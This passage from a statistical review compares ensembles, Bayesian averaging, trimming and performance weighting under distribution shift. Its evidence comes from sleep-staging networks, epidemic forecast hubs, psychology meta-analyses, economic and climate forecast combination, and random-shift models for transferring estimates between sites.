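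| Ensemble of SWA | 91.9 → 82.2 | 6.7 → 16.6 | 91.9 → 77.7 | 6.8 → 20.9 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 91.9 → 82.5 | 6.6 → 16.5 | 91.9 → 78.9 | 6.8 → 19.3 |

Averaging improved results modestly on ordinary mice and more under shift. For U-Sleep, the deep ensemble raised the F1 score under shift by 6.1 points and cut the Brier score by a third. Recalibrating the single network reduced its Brier score only from 24.2 to 23.9, so the ensemble's gain did not come merely from lowering the network's confidence.

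The evidence is weaker for CNN-GRU. The deep ensemble raised F1 by 2.6 points, which is less than the margin of 3.2 points either way in the single network's 95 per cent interval. The ensemble of SWA networks barely improved on a single network, and VGD came close to the deep ensemble with only one solution. Sørensen and colleagues drew their ensembles from a shared pool of 20 networks, and warn that the resulting intervals are probably too narrow.

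Even the best averaging method, an ensemble of SWAG networks, left much of the performance loss from the shift uncorrected. With U-Sleep, the ensemble scored 9.4 points lower on the shifted cohorts than on ordinary mice. Averaging cannot correct errors that all the networks share, and all ten were trained on the same mice.

Spindle, an older program that combines a network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another, also performed well under shift, without any averaging. On the shifted data its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 79.7 per cent. This was the highest in the study, though practically level with the U-Sleep ensemble's 79.5. The single networks scored 72.1 and 73.8. But Spindle's probabilities were much worse than the ensembles', and four of the five shifted cohorts came from the data set published with Spindle, which may have suited its design. Still,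 building in knowledge about sleep appears to have improved agreement with human scorers as much as averaging did.

Sørensen and colleagues also asked whether the averaged probabilities helped with four practical tasks. For the first three in the next table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last score measures the errors that remain when the program passes its most uncertain windows to a person, so lower is better. Each cell compares the single network with the best averaging method for that task.

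| Task | U-Sleep | CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting recordings from a shifted cohort | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| Detecting windows with faulty signals | 0.44 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Detecting windows on which two human scorers disagree | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| Errors left after referring uncertain windows | 0.054 → 0.026 | 0.055 → 0.036 |

Averaging did not consistently help to detect disagreement between scorers, and several averaging methods scored below the single network. This may be because people disagree about inherently ambiguous windows, whereas averaging over weights mainly adds information about what the network has not learned. Sørensen and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of uncertainty, but the part meant to capture ambiguity was not consistently better at finding disagreements than the total uncertainty.

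These results do not contradict those from HMC. Eight of the nine methods start from ordinarily trained networks or average them, so they may keep weights that the training data do not constrain near zero, whereas an accurate posterior sample would not. The sleep study supports averaging separately trained networks, but it gives no evidence about near-exact averaging because nobody ran HMC on these recordings.

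### A prior that depends on the new input

*EmpCov* fixes the prior before any deployment data arrive. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior change with the input x* that needs a prediction. They replace p(w) with

p(w | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp{∫ [Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, w) + log p(y | x*, w)] dy},

where the integral becomes a sum over the possible answers in a classification problem. With two answers, the new input contributes a factor of p(1 − p) to the prior, where p is the probability that the weights w give to one of them. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A setting of the weights that is 99 per cent sure about the new input therefore gets only 4 per cent as much prior weight, on account of that input, as one that leaves the answer open.

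If an input never varies in training, its weight can be large without affecting the fit. When that input takes a different value in a new case, a large weight tends to produce a confident prediction, and the prior now penalizes it. The new case has no known outcome, however, so this penalty is an assumption about how to treat unfamiliar inputs and cannot be tested with the source data.

Slavutsky and Blei need examples of shifted inputs to fit their method, but these are usually unavailable in advance. Instead, they draw many small random samples from the training data, some of which differ from the whole by chance, and treat these as artificial shifts. They also penalise differences in performance between the samples. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the deployment distribution, provided that every kind of deployment input occurs in the training data.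 The bright corner in the digit images does not meet this condition, because no resampling of the training images would produce it. The method also averages only over the last layer and keeps the earlier layers' weights from ordinary training, so it does not fix the kind of first-layer posterior that caused the failure under HMC.

The method had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests and the lowest or a comparable error in three regression tests. Three of the classification tests used distorted CIFAR-10 images. In another, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs, and the share of people with pale skin fell from 90 per cent in training to 10 per cent in testing. Slavutsky and Blei compared the method with three others that raise uncertainty with distance from the training data. They did not include deep ensembles, the strongest method in the sleep study, so the results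 do not show whether the new prior improves on them.

### Training on a trimmed loss

Robust estimation can be applied to neural networks by changing the training loss. A trimmed loss drops the share of training examples that the current weights fit worst and adjusts the weights to fit the rest. A redescending loss gradually reduces the influence of examples as their fit worsens, instead of dropping a fixed share. None of the experiments above used either loss, so they don't directly compare robust training with ensembles or Bayesian averages, but their set-ups allow some predictions.

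The proof of Lemma 1 requires only that the training loss depend on the weights through the network's outputs on the training images, which is true of trimmed and redescending losses. A single network trained on such a loss, with the usual penalty on large weights, would set the dead-pixel weights to zero and so ignore noise in the corners. A generalised Bayesian posterior built from the same loss would leave those weights at their prior and fail as the ordinary posterior did. Robustness to bad training examples therefore does not protect against this kind of shift.

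Trimming might create dead inputs. If a pixel is bright in only a few unusual training images and the loss drops all of them, the remaining data contain no information about that pixel's weight. The penalty then moves the weight to zero, so the pixel has no effect on the network's predictions after deployment, even if it matters there.

Slavutsky and Blei trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them distorted, and tested on 5,000 others, 4,500 of them distorted. If the distorted training images are the hardest to fit, a loss that trims the worst-fitting 10 per cent of examples removes exactly those that resemble nine tenths of the test set. If the test images had all been clean, the same trimming might have improved the result. Unlike trimming, Slavutsky and Blei's penalty on uneven performance gives more weight to a poorly fitted group.

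A network's uncertainty may also be a poor way to identify bad examples. In the sleep study, the single U-Sleep network scored 0.44 at detecting faulty signals, slightly worse than guessing, and the deep ensemble scored 0.51. Trimming may do better because it uses the error on a labelled training example instead of uncertainty about an unlabelled one. But a faulty recording can still have a low error if the fault does not change the sleep stage the network predicts.

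Ensembles have a complementary weakness, because ten networks trained on the same wrong labels can all learn the same error, and averaging would preserve it. A researcher can combine the two methods by training each member of an ensemble on a trimmed loss. A useful experiment would compare single networks and ensembles, each with and without trimming, while separately varying the share of wrong labels in training and the share of unusual but correctly labelled cases in deployment.

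## Records of forecasts and replications

Past forecasts and their outcomes are a more realistic test of weighting and trimming than simulated trials and most of the neural-network experiments, where researchers decide how far the deployment cases differ from the source data. Forecasters publish predictions weeks or years before the outcome, and conditions change in the meantime in ways that researchers don't control.

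### Forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza

In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from many research teams and combining them into one, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used for its official forecasts. The teams predicted reported deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead, and from July 2020 they also predicted reported cases. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of combining these forecasts.

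Each forecast is a set of quantiles. If a team's 0.9 quantile is 500 deaths, the team sees a 90 per cent chance of 500 deaths or fewer. For K quantiles qₖ at levels τₖ, and an outcome y, the score is

(1/K) Σₖ 2(1[y ≤ qₖ] − τₖ)(qₖ − y),

where 1[y ≤ qₖ] equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The penalty for the median is simply its distance from the outcome. For the 0.9 quantile, each death above it costs 1.8 and each death below it costs 0.2, so setting it too low is expensive.

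The simplest robust combination takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. The main alternative keeps the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gives team m the weight

wₘ = exp(−θrₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θrⱼ),

where rₘ is the team's score relative to a naive forecast that projects the latest count forward. The Hub chose θ each week to give the best combined score over the same 12 weeks. If two teams have relative scores of 0.8 and 1.0, their weights are equal at θ = 0 but 0.88 and 0.12 at θ = 10.

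These are performance weights, not the posterior probabilities of strict BMA. BMA would put the log marginal likelihood in the exponent, multiply by a model prior and use all the past data. It would also average the probability distributions instead of the quantiles. Suppose two teams have normal forecasts with standard deviations of 10, one centred on 100 deaths and the other on 200. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal forecast centred on 150, still with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their distributions gives a forecast with two peaks and a standard deviation of 51, which reflects the disagreement between the teams.

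Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts made through April 2021. They then scored the methods, unchanged, on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. They computed the weights from the counts available at the time, without later corrections, to avoid giving the weights an unfair advantage.

The median was usually better than the plain mean. Their scores were similar in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly because one team had submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data briefly contained a large spike of reported deaths, and the teams' forecasts then differed by orders of magnitude. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

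Performance weights improved forecasts of both cases and deaths during development. In the later test, they still improved forecasts of deaths, and the weighted median beat the simple median in nearly every week. For cases, however, the weighted median's average score was worse than the simple median's by about 2,400, in units of weekly cases.

Ray and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how stable the best teams were. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a good model can use them to predict a change in the trend of deaths, and a few teams did this consistently. No comparable early signal existed for cases. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had the best score by a wide margin, so the weighted combination began to rely on it. A few weeks later the wave was subsiding, but the team still predicted growth and had the worst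 score. Something similar happened with another team during the Omicron wave.

A rule that removed extreme forecasts would have discarded those of the one team that was right about Delta in July. That team's forecasts also had little effect on the simple median, so the median missed the early growth but was less affected by the team's later error. Past scores could not be used in either method to predict when the team's forecasts would become wrong.

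Limiting each team's weight reduced the damage. For cases, limits of around 0.2 or 0.3 worked best, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. Ray and colleagues tried this after seeing the failures, so it is weaker evidence than the results with fixed methods. They also applied the original methods to forecasts for 32 European countries, where the weighted combinations did worse than the simple median for both cases and deaths. About half the European teams covered only a few countries, so combinations of the ten best teams often included very few forecasts for any one country.

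Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared six weighted combinations with the simple median over three winters of US influenza hospital admissions. They calculated weights from the previous two, four or six weeks and capped each weight at 0.3. The table gives each combination's score divided by the simple median's, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

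| Method and weeks of past scores | US 2022–23 | US 2023–24 | US 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 2 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
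| Weighted mean, 4 | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In each of the six columns, at least one weighted combination beat the simple median, but no single method did so in all six, and an agency has to choose its method before the season begins. The weighted mean with a two-week record came closest, beating the median in five columns. In the other column, its score was 2.3 times the simple median's, worse than the naive forecast's 1.43 times. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the simple median may be preferable until one weighted method does better consistently. Different models also took part each year, so the weights had to start afresh every autumn.

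The influenza record also shows that a combined forecast can do well when most of its members are poor. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only six of 23 models beat the naive forecast in the first season, yet the combined forecast was the second most accurate. It fell to fifth the next season, and even combined forecasts performed less well during periods of rapid change.

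### Replications of psychology experiments

Psychology provides a test of Bayesian model averaging itself. A meta-analysis pools the published studies of an effect, but journals tend to publish studies that find one, and this publication bias makes the pooled estimate too large. Researchers can check the estimate against a registered replication, in which many laboratories repeat one experiment and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) matched 15 meta-analyses with such replications.

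Ordinary robust estimators help little against publication bias because it can affect most of the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing and journals publish only results more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The average published result is 2.34 standard errors too high, and the median is 2.24. Giving less weight to the extreme results changes little because the results that would correct the estimate are missing.

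Trim-and-fill tries to restore the missing results. It removes small studies with large effects that have no counterparts on the other side of the centre, estimates the centre from the remaining studies, then puts the removed studies back and adds invented mirror images of them. Selection models estimate how much more likely a journal is to publish a result in one range of p-values than in another. PET-PEESE fits a line or curve relating each study's effect to its standard error and takes the predicted effect at a standard error of zero.

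In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) average over 36 models instead of choosing one correction for publication bias. The models combine two options for the effect (present or absent), two for genuine variation between studies, and nine for publication bias. The nine are no bias, six selection models and the two regressions behind PET-PEESE. The prior gives half the probability to no bias and divides the rest equally between the two types of correction.

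One example of the method uses nine experiments from 2011 that claimed to show that people can sense future events. The next table shows how the result depends on the list of possible biases. Effects are in standard deviations, and every list also includes the possibility of no bias.

| Models of publication bias on the list | Bayes factor for a real effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two selection models | 98 | 0.149 |
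| Six selection models | 1.9 | 0.097 |
| Two regressions | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| All eight | 0.48 | 0.038 |

The selection models in the first list assume that journals favour significant results in either direction, while the four added ones assume that journals favour results in the expected direction. Adding these four removes nearly all the evidence for precognition. An analyst who had used only the first list would have reported strong evidence for it, and the posterior probabilities would not have shown that better models were missing.

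The full list did well against the 15 replications:

| Method | Estimate divided by replication's | Average excess | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 36 models | 1.16 | 0.026 | 0.164 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.050 | 0.256 |
| Earlier, shorter list of models | 2.05 | 0.171 | 0.218 |
| Single selection model | 2.19 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.206 | 0.259 |
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.259 | 0.310 |

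Trim-and-fill, which produced an estimate for only 14 of the 15 meta-analyses, removed about a fifth of the average excess. The 36-model average removed about nine tenths. Its typical error (the root mean squared difference from the replication) was still 0.164, so it corrected the overall bias much better than it predicted individual replications.

The method's results were also mostly inconclusive. Bartoš and colleagues counted a Bayes factor above 10 as evidence for an effect and one below 1/10 as evidence against it. By that standard, the results were inconclusive for six of the eight effects that the replications confirmed and six of the seven that they did not. The method supported the other two confirmed effects and wrongly supported the remaining unconfirmed one. The uncorrected meta-analyses supported all seven unconfirmed effects.

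Bartoš and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and these 15 pairs had already influenced its design. One reason they gave for adding PET-PEESE to the list was that it had outperformed selection models on the same pairs in Kvarven's comparison. In their simulations, the average over 36 models had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings but ranked ninth of 13 methods in the one designed to resemble psychology. It overcorrected there when researchers had strongly manipulated their analyses to reach significance, a practice that none of the 36 models describes directly. This problem did not affect most of the simulated data sets, but it may affect real studies.

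The replications are also an imperfect standard. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) tested whether publication bias could explain the whole gap. They removed every significant result in the expected direction from 13 of the meta-analyses, as if all of those results had been published because of bias. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but the estimate was still larger than the replication's in eight of the 13 cases. The test assumes that publication depends only on a result's direction and significance.

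Part of the gap may be a real distribution shift, because researchers often adapt an experiment to their own participants, whereas a multi-laboratory replication usually gives every site the same materials. One original experiment asked non-Muslim British students to imagine talking to a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites across nine countries again used Muslims as the other group, although prejudice towards them probably varies between those countries. In separate work on how people learn categories, two of the authors first obtained an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After they removed several small differences in procedure, the effect rose to 0.71.

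If a distribution shift explains part of the gap between meta-analytic estimates and replication effects, a correction that lowers the estimates to the replications' level may overstate publication bias. The corrected estimates would still predict similar replications well, but they could underestimate the effect in settings like those of the original studies. Meta-analyses with larger estimates tended to have larger replication effects, with a correlation of 0.72.

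A later extension, *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, covers studies that each contribute several related estimates. Fifteen replications are still too few to rank methods in detail, especially since experiments can differ for many reasons.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have a much longer record, having compared weighted combinations of forecasts with simple averages for more than fifty years. The simple average has often been more accurate. This is called the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy should help. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of economic growth and unemployment in which few weighting schemes beat the simple average. In the M4 competition, which compared methods on many time series, a simple average came third for yearly data, and a median of four simple methods came sixth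 for point forecasts overall.

The forecast combination puzzle, that a simple average usually beats estimated weights, has exceptions. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. For forecasts of US gross national product, Clemen and Winkler (1986) found that the best methods were the simple average, a method that ignored correlations between forecasters, and a Bayesian method with a prior under which the forecasters were interchangeable.

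A calculation with two forecasts shows why estimated weights can do harm. Let both forecasts be unbiased, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first has weight w, the combined forecast has error variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

The best weight is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/C, where C = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

In practice the analyst has to estimate w* from past errors. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in the supporting information to *Model averaging in ecology*, show that if the estimate is correct on average but has variance σ_w², the expected squared error becomes V(w*) + Cσ_w². The simple average has no estimation error, but using one half instead of w* adds C(w* − ½)² to V(w*). Estimated weights therefore beat the simple average only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and one half.

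Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.68, which gives a combined error variance of 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, so knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the variance by only 4 per cent. If the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next, an analyst who estimates the weight from n past forecasts can expect an error variance of 0.871 × [1 + 1/(n − 2)]. This is 0.98 after ten forecasts, about 0.91 after 24 and 0.88 after 100. With quarterly forecasts, the analyst would need about six years of records to match the simple average.

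More forecasters make the problem worse because there are more weights to estimate. With N forecasters and n past forecasts, estimation error multiplies the best possible error variance by 1 + (N − 1)/(n − N) under the same assumptions. With 40 past forecasts, this increases the variance by about 3 per cent for two forecasters and 30 per cent for ten.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of error and support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. In the example, ignoring the correlation changes the ideal weight from 0.68 to 0.59 and raises the variance only from 0.871 to 0.880, while making the estimate much more stable. After ten past forecasts, the expected variance is about 0.90, slightly lower than with equal weights and well below the 0.98 of the full method.

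*The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimated weights can bias the combination even when every individual forecast is unbiased, because the weights can be correlated with the forecasts they multiply. The formula above does not allow for this correlation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy can fail to distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, even when the estimated weights are better, because both combinations contain the same forecasts, whose variability can hide the effect of the weights. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that estimated weights are useless.

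Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish between trying to match the best single forecaster and trying to beat all of them. BMA suits the first aim because its weights eventually settle on one model, whereas stacking is meant for the second. Qian and colleagues propose adding the simple average to the candidate forecasts, so that a method that looks for the best candidate can choose the average when no single forecaster is clearly better.

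Trimming needs no past scores and depends only on how far apart the current forecasts are. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that trimming 10 to 30 per cent of the forecasts, or Winsorizing 15 to 45 per cent, was slightly more accurate than the mean and reduced the risk of large errors. More trimming helped when the forecasts varied more. Because the average gain was small, the main reason to trim is to protect against an occasional very bad forecast. The studies that Wang and colleagues review have mixed results on whether the median is more accurate than the mean.

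### Climate models and rankings that may not last

The calculation for two forecasts assumes that the more accurate forecaster will stay more accurate. Climate scientists who combine models have particular reason to doubt this. They can compare each model with past temperatures and rainfall, but they mainly need projections for a warmer climate, which no one can check for decades. A model that reproduces the past well may still respond incorrectly to conditions outside the record.

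Suppose an analyst knows the exact past error variances in the example above and gives the first model its best weight of 0.68. If the models keep their ranking, the error variance is 0.039 lower than with equal weights. If they exchange places, it is 0.117 higher, at 1.027, which is worse than using the better model alone. The loss is three times the gain, so this weighting has a lower expected error variance than equal weights only if the probability that the ranking holds is above 75 per cent. The analyst cannot determine this probability from past data, just as one could not determine the value of q for the tenth site from the other nine.

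Weigel and colleagues warned in 2010 that badly chosen weights for climate models can reduce accuracy more than ideal weights would improve it. Equal weights avoid that risk, but they do not remove errors that the models share. If every model has an error variance of 1 and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, the average of ten models has an error variance of 0.55, and the average of a hundred has 0.505. Trimming outliers does not remove a shared error either, because models that are wrong in the same way agree with each other and do not appear as outliers.

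### Length of record, stability and number of forecasts

A long record makes weights less noisy, but combining models may still improve accuracy little. *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (Ray and Reich, 2017) reports on combinations of three influenza models, trained on 14 seasons and tested on the next five. The combinations were about as accurate overall as the best single model, but more consistent from season to season. That consistency helps a health agency that does not know which model will be best next winter.

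In the COVID-19 forecasts, the forecasters' consistency mattered more than the length of their records. The weights for cases and deaths both used 12-week records, but only the forecasters of deaths were consistent enough for those records to be useful. Shorter records help weights respond to change, and Frutos and colleagues suggest this may explain why they did better in the volatile 2024–25 influenza season. Shorter records also make the weights noisier, which may be why no length was best in every season.

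The records support using medians or trimmed means when there are many forecasts and little information about which to trust. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends a trimmed mean when there are at least five methods, and unequal weights only when the analyst has good knowledge of the subject or of which method should be most accurate. With three forecasts, trimming one from each end leaves only one and loses most of the benefit of combining.

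The type of error can matter more than all of these considerations. In the epidemic forecasts, medians worked well against isolated software errors and faulty data because most teams did not make the same mistake at once. Publication bias can distort most of a literature, and averaging over explicit models of the bias gave the best results there, even though the individual meta-analyses were often too small to support a firm conclusion.

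The Forecast Hub kept the simple median for cases but adopted performance weights for deaths in November 2021. From January 2022, it limited any one team's weight to 0.3.

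## Measured shifts and tests of AI systems

The nine hospitals' results cannot show how likely the tenth hospital is to resemble the ninth. An analyst who has seen many results from one site applied at another can judge this better, because the sizes of past shifts can serve as a prior for the next one. Statisticians have recently measured such shifts between laboratories, shops, US states and survey years.

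### How far effects move between laboratories

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used data from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. The projects included 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the researchers treated one site in every pair as the source and the other as the deployment site, then predicted the deployment site's estimate without using its outcomes.

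Prediction intervals that assumed no shift contained the second site's estimate less than the intended 95 per cent of the time. Reweighting the first site's participants to match the second site's on characteristics such as age, gender and education did not fix this. The intervals sometimes missed even more often, because the reweighted analysis understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result from welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites.

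They then split each difference between sites into two parts. Let φ be a quantity whose average is the effect of interest, and let φₛ(x) be its average at the source among people with characteristics x. Then

E_deploy[φ] − E_source[φ] = {E_deploy[φₛ(x)] − E_source[φₛ(x)]} + E_deploy[φ − φₛ(x)].

The term in braces reflects a change in who took part. The last term reflects a change in how people with the same recorded characteristics responded, and computing it requires outcomes from the deployment site. Jin and colleagues divided this term by the standard deviation of φ − φₛ(x) at the source. They measured the covariate shift by the typical difference between the two sites' average characteristics, also in standard deviations.

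On these scales, the hidden shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift and tended to grow with it. The ratio of hidden to covariate shift was roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. If this were exact, the hidden shift would exceed the covariate shift in about 18 per cent of cases and 1.5 times its size in about 5 per cent. Recorded characteristics were therefore of little use for correcting the estimates, but they were a good guide to how wide the intervals should be. Intervals based on this relation had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

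### The random-shift model

A model that Jeong and Rothenhäusler introduced offers an explanation. Divide all possible cases into many small cells according to their inputs and outcomes. At a new site, many minor accidents of recruitment and practice make some cells slightly more common and others slightly rarer, with no overall direction. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, add a systematic change to this picture. For a case (x, y) in cell j, they write

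p_deploy(x, y) / p_source(x, y) = w(x_D) × Wⱼ / W̄.

Here x_D stands for the inputs that shift systematically, and w is a fixed function of them. Each Wⱼ is a random positive number, and W̄ is their average over all J cells. If every Wⱼ equals 1, the model reduces to ordinary covariate shift. If w equals 1 everywhere, the whole shift is random.

Suppose the shift is entirely random. In large samples, the difference between the source and deployment averages of any quantity f is then approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

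(1/n_source + 1/n_deploy + δ²) × Var(f), where δ² = Var(W)/J.

The first two terms are ordinary sampling error and shrink as the samples grow. The third is the random shift, which more data from the same two sites cannot reduce. Since δ² is the same for every quantity, the analyst can estimate it from characteristics that both sites record and then apply it to an outcome known only at the source. If dₖ is the difference between the sites' averages of characteristic k, in standard deviations, the estimate is the value of δ² that solves

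(1/L) Σₖ dₖ² / (1/n_source + 1/n_deploy + δ²) = 1

for L characteristics, or zero if the differences are no larger than sampling error would produce.

In an invented example, one hospital has tested the X-ray program on 1,000 images and found it 80 per cent accurate. The tenth hospital has 1,000 images with no confirmed diagnoses. Across twenty recorded characteristics, such as patient age and image contrast, the average squared difference between the two sets is 0.01. Sampling error accounts for 0.002 of that, so δ² is 0.008 and δ is 0.089. A single reading, scored as right or wrong, has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points when accuracy is 80 per cent. The random shift in accuracy therefore has a standard deviation of 0.089 × 40, or 3.6 points.

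The 95 per cent interval for the program's accuracy at the tenth hospital is 80 ± 7.4 per cent, compared with ± 2.5 if the analyst ignores the shift. Testing a million images at the first hospital would narrow it only to ± 7.0. The 1,000 source images give the same precision as 1/(0.001 + 0.008), or 111, images would without the shift. A power prior with an exponent of 0.11 would discount them by the same amount, but here the exponent comes from measured differences instead of the analyst's judgement. The estimate of δ is rough, because with twenty uncorrelated characteristics the data are compatible with a random shift in accuracy of 2.5 to 5.5 points.

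Jin and Rothenhäusler treat the two kinds of shift differently. They correct a systematic shift by reweighting, but argue that reweighting for a random one chases noise. For a random shift they fit a model that predicts outcomes from inputs at the source, then average its predictions over both sites' inputs. The source inputs get the weight

(1/n_deploy) / (1/n_source + δ² + 1/n_deploy),

which is 0.1 in the example and would be 0.5 without a shift. They prove that, if the shift is purely random, this pooling has a large-sample variance no greater than that of weights that balance the characteristics exactly, even when the outcome model is correct.

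A systematic shift should stand out because it is too large to be random. When there are twenty characteristics, Jin and Rothenhäusler's diagnostic flags any that differ by more than about 3.0 standard errors, which is 0.30 standard deviations here. If the share of clear images fell from 75 to 25 per cent, the change would be 1.15 standard deviations, so the diagnostic would flag it and the analyst would reweight for it.

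This procedure replaces a guess about the tenth hospital with an estimate, but it assumes that outcomes shift by as much as recorded characteristics do, which cannot be tested with the source data. Suppose the tenth hospital's patients have the unfamiliar disease that may explain the ninth hospital's 60 per cent, and no recorded characteristic reveals it. A fall of 20 points is 5.6 standard deviations of the estimated random shift, and the model gives it a probability of less than one in ten million. An analyst who considers such a fall a real possibility has to keep a separate transfer model for it, with a prior probability such as q.

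Jin and colleagues similarly warn that the random-shift model may be inappropriate if one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. Their own data came from laboratories trying to repeat the same experiment, where small deviations in all directions are plausible.

### Tests on sites, shops and surveys

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested their estimators on three data sets and compared them with two reweighting methods. One also uses an outcome model, and the other chooses the least variable weights that balance the sites' average characteristics.

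The first data set, the Pipeline project, covers ten hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations. Its leader invited laboratories where the original finding was expected to replicate, so large systematic differences were unlikely. Both reweighting methods had large errors and low coverage. For one hypothesis, pooling reduced the typical error by up to 40 per cent compared with reweighting plus an outcome model.

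In the second data set, the researchers deliberately chose 13 panels of participants that differed from each other. The hybrid estimator, which reweights for systematic shifts and pools for random ones, usually had the lowest error, as the theory predicts. Pure pooling was almost as accurate, which suggests that treating the whole shift as random can be a good approximation even when part of it is systematic.

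The third and hardest test was to predict the share of people in one US state with incomes above $50,000, given full data from another state. The new estimators again had lower errors than reweighting, but their intervals for California, New York and Tennessee still contained the true estimate too rarely. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that income may shift more between states than the recorded characteristics do, and propose increasing δ² for the outcome as a sensitivity check. Analysts would again have to use judgement to choose the size of the increase.

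The analyst may instead have some outcomes from the deployment site. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, consider a common case in which privacy rules or business practice keep individual records out of reach but the site publishes averages for subgroups. Their method, SAGE, trains a predictor on source records and then moves its coefficients in the direction that the published averages indicate. The length of the move is a fraction γ of a full correction:

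γ = (1/n_source + δ²) / (1/n_source + δ² + 1/n_deploy).

A Bayesian calculation gives the same fraction. Suppose the source and the deployment summaries each give one measurement of an unknown average, the prior for that average is flat, and the prior for the shift between the sites is normal with variance δ² times that of a single observation. The posterior mean then gives the deployment measurement the weight γ. SAGE thus resembles an ordinary Bayesian estimate whose prior comes from the measured differences between the sites.

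Zhang and Rothenhäusler used SAGE to predict people's blood lead levels from 16 characteristics. They trained on 1,000 people from one year of a US health survey and predicted levels in another year at least ten years away. The table shows the mean squared error averaged over 15 pairs of years. The columns differ in how many people the published averages describe.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
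|---|---|---|
| Source predictor, unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Full correction (γ = 1) | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Correction that assumes no shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Best possible γ, chosen with the test data | 0.074 | 0.078 |

The formula for γ explains the fourth row. With no shift, averages from 10 people get a weight of 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, next to 1,000 source records, so an analyst who assumes no shift barely changes the predictor. Including δ² in the formula greatly reduces the weight of the source records, so averages from even ten people change the predictor noticeably.

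Entropy balancing weights the source records as evenly as possible while reproducing the published averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) shows that this method estimates the deployment average correctly in large samples if only the inputs shift and either the outcome or the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of the averaged quantities. Zhang and Rothenhäusler prove that when the shift is random, entropy balancing amounts to a full correction in large samples, so it can overcorrect when the averages are noisy.

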